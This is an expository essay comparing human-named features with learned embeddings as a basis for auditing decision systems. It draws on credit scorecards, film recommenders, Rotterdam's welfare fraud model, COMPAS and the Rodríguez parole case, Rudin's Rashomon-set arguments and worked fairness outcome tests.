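# Human-defined features versus learned representations as a basis for auditing deployed systems

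## Named features, learned embeddings and what an audit does

Banks, welfare offices, employers and websites use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to investigate, whom to interview and what to show. Such a model turns inputs into an output, usually a score. In many of these models, people chose and named the inputs, for example "missed payments in the last year". In many others, the model computes its score from lists of numbers that a training procedure produces to represent a person, a film or a piece of text, and nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual numbers.

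Named inputs plausibly make a system easier to check for faults, argue with and repair. But their effect is easy to confuse with that of two other properties that often accompany them, which are the simplicity of the formula that combines the inputs and access, meaning how much of the system the examiner can obtain. A model with readable inputs may combine them in a way that nobody can follow, and even a very simple model may sit on a server that no outsider can reach.

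### A loan score and a film recommender

A feature, or attribute, is an input that a model uses to reach its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of the credit-scoring company FICO, whose features include the average age of a borrower's accounts, the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. FICO sorts each value into a range, each range has a weight, and a standard method called logistic regression turns the total into a probability.

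Features like these are legible because a non-specialist can understand the name and the value, and can check the value against the facts. If the file shows three late payments and the borrower's bank statements show two, the borrower can identify the error and use the statements to prove it.

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a film recommender that represents every film and every user as a vector, or list of numbers. All the vectors have the same length, say 20 to 100 numbers. To predict a user's rating of a film, the recommender multiplies each number in the user's vector by the number in the same position in the film's vector, then adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product. Training adjusts all the vectors together until the predictions come close to ratings that users have already given, with a penalty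 on large numbers in the vectors that discourages the model from merely memorising those ratings.

A vector of this kind is a learned representation, or embedding. Some of its numbers may track something obvious, such as comedy versus drama, and others something vaguer, such as quirkiness, but Koren and colleagues warn that some may be "completely uninterpretable". They contrast the method with the Music Genome Project, used by the internet radio service Pandora, in which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. The two methods do much the same job, but people defined the characteristics that Pandora uses.

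### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

If a user has the vector (2, 1) and a film has the vector (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees changes the user's to (−1, 2) and the film's to (−3, 1), but the score is still (−1) × (−3) + 2 × 1 = 5. Applying the same rotation to every user and film leaves every prediction unchanged. But the user's first number has changed from 2 to −1, so an auditor who had labelled that number "liking for comedy" would now conclude that the same person, with the same recommendations, dislikes it.

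Rotating the user and film vectors together leaves every score unchanged, whatever the angle or number of dimensions. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so for a user vector p and a film vector q the new score (Qp)ᵀ(Qq) = pᵀQᵀQq = pᵀq, the old score. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the equivalent result for models that mix ordinary numerical features with embeddings, and advises against interpreting specific coordinate values. The training penalty doesn't favour one rotation over another either, because it depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

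Koren and colleagues saw meaning in the axes of their model. When they plotted films by the first two factors from Netflix's ratings, lowbrow comedies and horror films fell at one end of the first axis and serious dramas with strong female leads at the other. This pattern is real, because rotating the whole plot leaves every film in the same place relative to the others. But after the rotation, the pattern no longer lines up with the first axis.

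Some models allow rescaling as well as rotation. Multiplying every user's first number by 10 and dividing every film's first number by 10 turns the user above into (20, 1) and the film into (0.1, 3), and the score is still 5. But the rescaling changes how alike two films appear. For the films that were originally (1, 3) and (3, 1), cosine similarity, a common measure based on the angle between two vectors, rises from 0.6 to about 0.97. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that one common training objective allows such rescaling, and that in an extreme case a permitted choice makes every item wholly dissimilar to every other. An objective that penalises user vectors and item vectors separately, as Koren and colleagues' does, fixes the scale. So an auditor who wants to know which customers a system treats as alike first has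 to find out how the developers trained it.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried the same thing on small neural networks, transforming a hidden layer and undoing the transformation in the weights that take it as input. Every prediction stayed the same. Cain then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation. On average, 72% of the neighbours that appeared on either list appeared on both. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but on lists of ten it means an average of fewer than two replacements each, which is a moderate effect.

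In most neural networks, a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, which breaks the exact symmetry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this only makes coordinates more likely to line up with recognisable properties, and that many still respond to several unrelated things.

### Readable inputs and simple formulas

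The film recommender applies a simple formula to inputs that nobody can read, but a system can also apply a complicated formula to readable inputs. In 2017 the city of Rotterdam began using a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to flag suspected fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. According to the web page *rotterdam risk scores*, these inputs pass through 500 decision trees, each of which outputs a number. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Rotterdam used gradient boosting, a method in which training adds trees one after another, each to reduce the error that the earlier ones left, and the model sums their outputs.

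More than two decades ago, the Dutch employment agency made a scorecard called the *fraudescorekaart* available nationally. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, it also produced risk scores for benefits recipients, but from a spreadsheet of risk variables and weights. The agency phased it out nationally in 2020, but some municipalities kept using other software that contained the same scoring.

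| | Simple formula | Complex formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable inputs** | *Fraudescorekaart*: named variables with weights | Rotterdam's fraud model: 315 named inputs, 500 boosted trees |
| **Learned inputs** | Film recommenders based on matrix factorisation: one dot product of two embeddings | ChatGPT: embeddings of text that pass through many non-linear layers |

Debates about opaque models tend to compare short scorecards with deep networks and overlook boosted trees on named attributes, which are a common choice for spreadsheet-style data. There are also intermediate cases, such as Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, which Lighthouse Reports also examined. It used an "explainable boosting machine" on 15 features. This is an additive model, which computes a separate curve for each feature and adds them up, so an examiner can plot each one.

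Lipton names the two properties in the table. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. A third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these notions. By these definitions, the film recommender is more or less simulatable but not decomposable. Rotterdam's trees are nearly the opposite, since each question in each tree makes sense by itself but no one could work through 500 trees by hand for every case.

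### When named features are hard to read

Lipton's main warning is that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are not necessarily more interpretable than deep networks, despite the popular belief that they are. A linear model with very many inputs is no longer simulatable. To match a deep network's performance, it also often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it less decomposable too. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs may be more meaningful. The film recommender fits this point fairly well, since its inputs are star ratings that any user could check line by line and only its intermediate vectors are unreadable.

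A model's weights can be hard to interpret even when its features are easy to understand. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, came to a similar view from working with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse using a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear model with over 400 handmade features worded in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and a domain expert could not imagine why that would indicate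 lower risk.

Zytek and colleagues also searched the literature and found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, of which only 30 offered any definition. Seven of those defined them as features that people had selected or engineered, or that resembled such features. In place of this they propose a taxonomy, which they illustrate with a model that predicts a car's top speed:

- *Readable* features use words or codes that the user knows. "Horsepower" is readable and "x12" is not.
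- *Human-worded* features use the phrasing most natural to the user. "Colour is blue: TRUE" is readable but fails here.
- *Understandable* features refer to real-world quantities that people can reason about. Horsepower qualifies; horsepower rescaled to suit the model does not.
- *Meaningful* features are ones that the user has reason to connect with the outcome, as colour has no obvious connection with speed.
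- *Abstract concepts* combine several measurements into one idea, such as the car's "quality".
- *Trackable* features come with a route back to the raw data.
- *Simulatable* features let the user recompute the value. "Yearly miles travelled" fails, since it might be a total, an average or a trend.

Three further properties matter mainly to developers: whether a feature is predictive, whether the model can accept it, and whether its form gives the best predictions. Designing for these properties can make features harder for readers to understand. For example, splitting a category into yes-or-no columns lets a linear model use it but produces the sort of wording that baffled the screeners.

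In these terms, a legible feature has to be readable, understandable and trackable, but it does not have to be meaningful. Anyone can check whether a date of birth is missing, even if they don't see how that relates to risk. FICO's debt ratio poses a milder problem, because a borrower cannot recompute it without knowing which debts count.

### Auditing, contesting and correcting

An *audit* is an examination of a system by someone looking for faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes among possible auditors the staff of the organisation that runs the system, independent firms it hires, and third parties such as regulators and journalists. An auditor needs a criterion and enough evidence to test the system against it. Legible features are only sometimes relevant evidence. For instance, New York City's Local Law 144 requires automated hiring tools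 to undergo a yearly bias audit, which must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor can calculate these from a tool's results and the candidates' demographic records without knowing any of its features.

To *contest* a particular decision is to challenge it as the person affected by it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish this from recourse, which shows an applicant how to get a different answer, perhaps by paying off a loan, on the assumption that the refusal was right. Someone who contests a refusal suspects that it was wrong, and an explanation alone may not help them much. In the example that opens *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a refused borrower learns that the reasons were a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, but has no way to test whether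 the decision was correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards. The first is a wrong feature value whose correction would change the result. To find one, people need to see the values on file and query the model with the corrected ones. The second is disagreement among equally good models. If a lender's training process could as easily have produced a model that approved the loan, there is reason to doubt the refusal. The third is evidence that was missing from the model's inputs, such as a student's drafts in a cheating case. Only the first kind depends directly on inputs that people can interpret. An applicant can use a bank statement to dispute a count of late payments, but not to show that one number in an embedding is wrong. The other two kinds can be used, at least in principle, whether or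 not people can interpret the inputs.

To *correct* is to repair a wrong record, a wrong decision or a faulty model. Repairing a record requires knowing where the wrong value came from; Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of public records that belong to someone else with the same name. Repairing a decision requires someone with the authority to reopen it. Repairing a model requires knowing what caused the fault, which may not be visible in the inputs. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. The fault lay in the objective, the quantity the developers had told the system to maximise.

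### Levels of access

Readable or not, features help only those who can see them. Auditors may have access to any of the following, alone or in combination:

- *Outputs only*, or black-box access. The auditor submits inputs and observes what comes back. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car and regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it yields evidence about the very system in use.
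- *Code without weights*. This reveals what kinds of input the system takes and how its parts connect, as when the social network X published its recommender's structure. Systems with identical code can still behave very differently once trained.
- *Weights*, or white-box access. The auditor can inspect every number that training produced, along with the intermediate computations.
- *Training data and records of development*. These can expose skewed samples or an ill-chosen objective. The data alone does not determine the finished model, since the same data can give rise to many.

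"Grey-box" access is a looser term. Cen and Alur use it for extra information such as the probabilities behind an answer, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs and settings that a business holds when it runs somebody else's model. That work treats the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator and an outside regulator as the typical black-box one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals from the leading AI companies.

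Legible features probably matter more as auditors get more access to a system. An auditor who sees only outputs can vary a loan applicant's late payments or a viewer's film ratings and observe the result, and it makes little difference that the film system uses a learned embedding. The difference is large when the auditor can see the weights, because they can interpret a weight on "late payments" but not one on an arbitrary embedding coordinate.

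Such access is uncommon even for public systems. In Rotterdam, reporters obtained the code, the training data and the model, which Lighthouse Reports calls unprecedented for a system of this kind. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials sent some of the key information by accident and that most municipalities are less forthcoming. An account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that in 2021, external auditors with government backing found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased outputs. The city then paused its use of the model.

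## The view that systems should be built from features people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research has made a similar case, drawing on medical risk prediction, and Berk Ustun, a collaborator of Rudin's, has developed methods that learn short scorecards from data. All three want a formula that a person can follow as well as named inputs, so Rotterdam's 500-tree model would not satisfy them, even though all 315 of its inputs had names.

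### Rudin's argument

An explanation of a complex model is usually a second, simpler model built to reproduce the first one's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the copy cannot be perfect, because an organisation with a perfect simple copy would not need the original. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people who receive explanations cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

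A copy can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it calculates them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied. A copy that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and a defendant would then read that race was the reason for the prediction, though the original model never used it. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to assess risk. ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin's criticism concerns how COMPAS computes scores and doesn't settle whether they disadvantage black defendants relative to white ones.

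Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that most affect an image classifier's output. In Rudin's example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps show which parts of the photograph matter but not how the network uses them.

A readable model can be explained by stating the rules it uses to make predictions. The program CORELS used Florida data to produce a complete model of rearrest with three rules. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can see which rule applied, and a judge can see that the seriousness of the current charge plays no part. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency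 in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) value these rules because anyone can see what the model does and criticise it, though they do not recommend using them.

The last step in Rudin's argument is that a readable model of about the same accuracy usually exists. On the Florida data, for example, the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project she worked on to predict electrical failures in New York, results from different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly, which a benchmark with a fixed dataset would not measure.

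Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computing, analyst time and subject knowledge, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from three published rules. She writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience, mostly in fields that use tabular data.

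Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The first problem requires a simpler formula, and the second requires disclosure.

### From log-odds to points

A scorecard gives points for each feature and adds them up. Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression, the method that Lipton describes for FICO. If *p* is the probability that a borrower repays, the odds of repayment are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Logistic regression sets the natural logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features:

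ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. If a missed payment has a weight of −0.69, it halves the odds of repayment whatever else is on the borrower's file, because e^−0.69 is about 0.5.

The lender then chooses a convenient scale, such as one where an increase of 20 points doubles the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the log-odds, so one unit of log-odds equals 20/ln 2, or about 28.9 points. The missed payment therefore lowers the score by 0.69 × 28.9, or about 20 points.

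If a lender decides that 500 points should mean even odds of repayment and that every 20 points above that should double the odds, a score of 600 means five doublings, or odds of 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance of repayment. One missed payment lowers the score by 20 points to 580, the odds to 16 to 1 and the chance to 94%. For a borrower at 500 points, the same 20 points lower the chance from 50% to 33%. A borrower who has the scorecard and can prove that the payment arrived on time can work out the corrected score by hand.

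Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression to whole numbers tends to make the card less accurate. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed, searches for whole-number weights directly, typically between −10 and 10. It minimises the following quantity:

average prediction loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points

The program therefore includes a feature on the card only if the feature reduces the loss by at least λ. With ten candidate features there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible cards, so the program has to rule out most of them without trying each one. Their older method, SLIM, measures loss by counting wrong classifications instead, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before using RiskSLIM.

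A short scorecard can still contain bad features. The Burgess model of 1928, which predicted parole violations, gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who reads the scorecard can object to both features, but a prisoner could use documents to disprove only the claim about immigration.

### Additive models and the asthma curve

In a plain logistic regression, each extra year of age changes the log-odds by the same amount. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

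*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, *β*₀ is a baseline and each *f* is a curve for one feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, *g* converts the probability to log-odds, so the height of a curve is the amount it adds to the log-odds. The model can also include terms for pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fits such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict who will die. Its age curve, measured in log-odds, is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10% (−2.197 in log-odds) and the other features contribute nothing, the predicted risk is about 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86.

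The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might be due to changes in activity and health insurance at retirement, and that the dip is probably an accident of having very few patients that old. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) repairs the dip by requiring that the risk never falls with age.

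In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients hospitals could safely treat at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but a separate program that learned readable rules from the data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld that care from them.

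The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, the pattern appeared again in the additive model. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not raise or lower the scores overall. In the model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original researchers had not noticed these two patterns.

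The neural networks also had readable inputs, including asthma, so the case is mainly evidence for using a simple formula. The names still mattered, because a doctor can recognise "asthma lowers risk" as dangerous but could not judge a similar effect for an unnamed number in an embedding. An auditor could also have found the problem by giving a neural network the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they already suspected asthma. The additive model shows every curve, so an auditor can find the problem without knowing where to look.

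The asthma curve needs repair only if the model will guide treatment. Caruana notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

A feature's name can also be misleading. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero because staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The "heart rate" feature therefore mostly recorded whether someone had noted an abnormal rate.

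Reading every curve also becomes impractical as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues built a model with more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Lipton's warning about very large linear models therefore applies to additive models too, and *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) makes the same point about rule lists and trees.

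### Glenn Rodríguez's parole score

In July 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison since he took part in a fatal armed robbery at 16. He had no disciplinary infractions in the previous ten years, but the board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Question 19 on the COMPAS form asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had wrongly ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

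Rodríguez could find the error because the question was in plain English. Showing that the error had affected his score was harder, because Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. So he compared forms with other prisoners and found one whose answers matched his except on question 19. Then an evaluator reassessed another prisoner and changed that answer from "yes" to "no", and the prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

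The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. Rodríguez returned to the board in January 2017 with the old score and won parole anyway. Wexler's shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), attributes the failure to the missing weights, which left Rodríguez unable to explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it. The longer account suggests this was only part of the problem, since the prison did not act even though he had good evidence of the effect and a written admission of the mistake.

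The case is good evidence that readable features help people find wrong records. It is also evidence against secrecy, since published weights would have let Rodríguez calculate the effect himself. It is much weaker evidence against complex formulas. Rudin, Wang and Coker report that Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If this also holds for the misconduct score, Rodríguez would have needed little more than the weights and the scorecard arithmetic above to calculate the effect. The three rules from Florida don't apply directly to his case, because they predict rearrest and the board relied on a prediction of misconduct in prison.

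Northpointe says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin, Wang and Coker reply that the person who receives the score does not. They also found that the formula in the company's guide for practitioners had risk changing linearly with age, but the Florida scores did not follow that pattern. Northpointe answered that the formula was only an informal description. Outsiders who have a readable formula therefore still need a way to check that the system uses it.

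Question 19 is a poor feature because it asks for the evaluator's opinion, even though the form also uses the official disciplinary record. Rodríguez saw that some prisoners with recent violence on their records had received a "no" on this question and a low score.

Longer forms also leave more room for error. Rudin calculates that if staff enter each of COMPAS's 130 or more factors with a 1% error rate, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake (about 73% if errors are independent). But any one score uses only a minority of those factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker say the violent-reoffending score uses at most 26, so about 23% of forms would contain an error that could affect it. That is still a serious rate, and a shorter scorecard would reduce it.

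### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class *F* whose error on the training data is within some tolerance *θ* of the best model's:

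Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ* }

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that several kinds of model performed about equally well on loan data that FICO released for a competition, but relied on different features. Scrambling the values of one feature, an external estimate of risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of an additive model by only 1%.

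To show that a large set of accurate models includes a simple one, Rudin and colleagues assume that every complex model has a simpler model within some distance δ. For example, a shallow tree may give nearly the same predictions as a deep one. If the Rashomon set of accurate models contains everything within δ of some complex model, it also contains that model's simpler neighbour, which is therefore both simple and accurate. If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, there are several simple, accurate models to choose from.

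The argument depends on there being many models that perform nearly as well as the best (a large Rashomon set), and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noisy outcomes tend to lead to this. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so part of what a complex model learns from past borrowers is chance. Analysts who notice that their model does worse on new cases than on past ones switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share performs nearly as well as the best. On 19 datasets, this share fell as the researchers allowed more complex trees or linear models.

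Rudin (2025) gives the newest full statement of the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together, provided that the outcomes are noisy enough and the simple models can approximate the complex ones. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and carefully optimised trees. Breiman thought that accurate models usually had to be complex, but Rudin suggests that he had in mind only linear models and the cruder trees that computers could build in 1984. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that one of his scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network, but Breiman regarded this as an exception.

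The same theory supports Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards. Real loan outcomes are noisy, so someone fitting a simple model to them probably has many good models to choose from. The outputs of an existing black box have no such noise, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when fitting a model to the black box's outputs, even where there is none when fitting one to the real outcomes.

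A simple, accurate model may exist and still be very hard to find. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with four levels of questions and only 20 features. A Rashomon set, the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, can count as large and still make up as little as 10⁻³⁷% of the possible models. The paper's program, PRAXIS, finds nearly all the good small trees for a dataset far faster than earlier methods. Users can then pick one that fits their knowledge of the subject or their standards of fairness.

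When there are many good models, an applicant whom one scorecard rejects might pass under another. Freiesleben and colleagues identify this as one of the grounds for contesting a decision. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies the same kind of arbitrariness in predictions of reoffending. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The objection also applies to a readable scorecard, unless its makers can give a reason for choosing it over the others.

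The main reply to Rudin is that the argument holds for tables of data but may not hold for raw images or text. Rudin accepts much of this, writing that neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where there is little noise because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), which is sympathetic to readable models, also distinguishes tables from images and natural language. The assumption about simple neighbours also looks doubtful for images, because a short rule about individual pixels would fail if the chair moved within the picture. Rudin and colleagues therefore want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions such as cases where nobody has a practical way to build one.

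Some researchers are trying to extend the view to images and text. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, so that a bird counts as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But they learn in training what counts as similar, so a reader can see which parts a network matched without knowing how it judged them similar. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first method for finding many good models of this type, and notes that earlier methods for computing Rashomon sets all dealt with yes-or-no predictions from tables. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attempts something similar for text by restricting the possible models during training.

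Even for tables, the Rashomon argument compares different formulas applied to the same inputs. It does not show that the named features preserve everything useful in the bank transactions or case notes people derived them from. The amount of noise also depends on the inputs. Whether a borrower will default may look largely random given 23 features, and less so given every transaction in the account. A lender could therefore accept the whole argument and still find that an embedding of the transactions predicts default better than any model built on the table.

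## The view that auditors should test what a system does

An auditor with a lender's scorecard can work out one applicant's score by hand. But the auditor cannot work out from the card alone how many women the lender will refuse, or how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, because those numbers also depend on who applies. To find them, the auditor has to run the card on a large group of applicants and count the results, and the same procedure works on a model that nobody can read. Readable features may therefore help less than they appear to in auditing how a system treats groups.

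Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) build a theory of discrimination law on this point in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it," they write, and they mean this as a mathematical limit. This is an exaggeration for the three rules from Florida, since anyone can read off the prediction for a given defendant. But Kleinberg and colleagues mainly compare algorithms with human decision makers. An employer who turns down a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, whereas an investigator can rerun a screening program on the same application with one fact changed, as often as they like.

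Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that trained it. A gap in hiring rates might come from the outcome the developers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied, a scoring rule that predicts badly, or real differences between the groups. An investigator needs the training data and the stated objective to tell these causes apart, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep both and hand them over. This is much more than black-box access, but it does not require a formula that people can read.

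Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, and that it can help tax cheats avoid an audit. They prefer technical tools that let an organisation prove things about its decisions without revealing everything. With a cryptographic commitment, for example, an agency publishes its rule in a sealed digital envelope and can later prove that it applied that rule and no other. This would address the doubt about whether Northpointe's published formula was the one it used. But a sealed rule can still be a bad one, so somebody also has to test what it does.

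### Four outcome tests

An outcome test checks what a system does to different people or groups, without looking inside it. Suppose a lender's model uses income, missed payments and years at the current address. All three features are easy to understand, and none mentions ethnicity. Consider 2,000 applicants with the same income and no missed payments, half from group A and half from group B, so that only years at the current address can affect the model's output. In each group, 800 people would repay. But people in group B are more likely to rent, so they move more often.

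| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, three years or more at the address | 800 | 720 |
| Group A, under three years | 200 | 80 |
| Group B, three years or more at the address | 400 | 320 |
| Group B, under three years | 600 | 480 |

Across both groups, 87% of the long-stayers and 70% of the recent movers would repay. The model learns these two figures as its scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 80%.

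*Selection rates.* The auditor divides one group's approval rate by the other's:

(approved in B ÷ applicants in B) ÷ (approved in A ÷ applicants in A) = 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5

This is the impact ratio that New York's hiring law requires. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The true positive rate is the share of good payers whom the lender approves. It is 720 ÷ 800, or 90%, in group A and 320 ÷ 800, or 40%, in group B. The false positive rate is the share of bad payers whom the lender approves, which is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%, in both groups. An auditor who checked only the false positive rate would find no difference between the groups. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives the usual names for these standards: "demographic parity" requires equal selection rates, "equal opportunity" requires equal true positive rates,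 and "equalized odds" requires equal true positive and false positive rates.

To test calibration, the auditor takes people with the same score and compares the share in each group who repay. Among people who score 70%, 40% of group A and 80% of group B repay. The model therefore underestimates the risk of recent movers in group A and overestimates it in group B.

In a paired query, the auditor submits the same application twice with one fact changed. Changing the applicant's ethnicity has no effect, because the model doesn't use it. Changing "two years at this address" to "four years" turns a refusal into an approval. From the second pair, the auditor learns that time at the address affected the decision, but needs the group figures to see that it matters more for group B.

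The address feature is a proxy for group membership. Three-quarters of the recent movers belong to group B, compared with a third of the long-stayers. A careful reader of the feature list might have suspected this, but could not have estimated the size of the effect without data on both groups.

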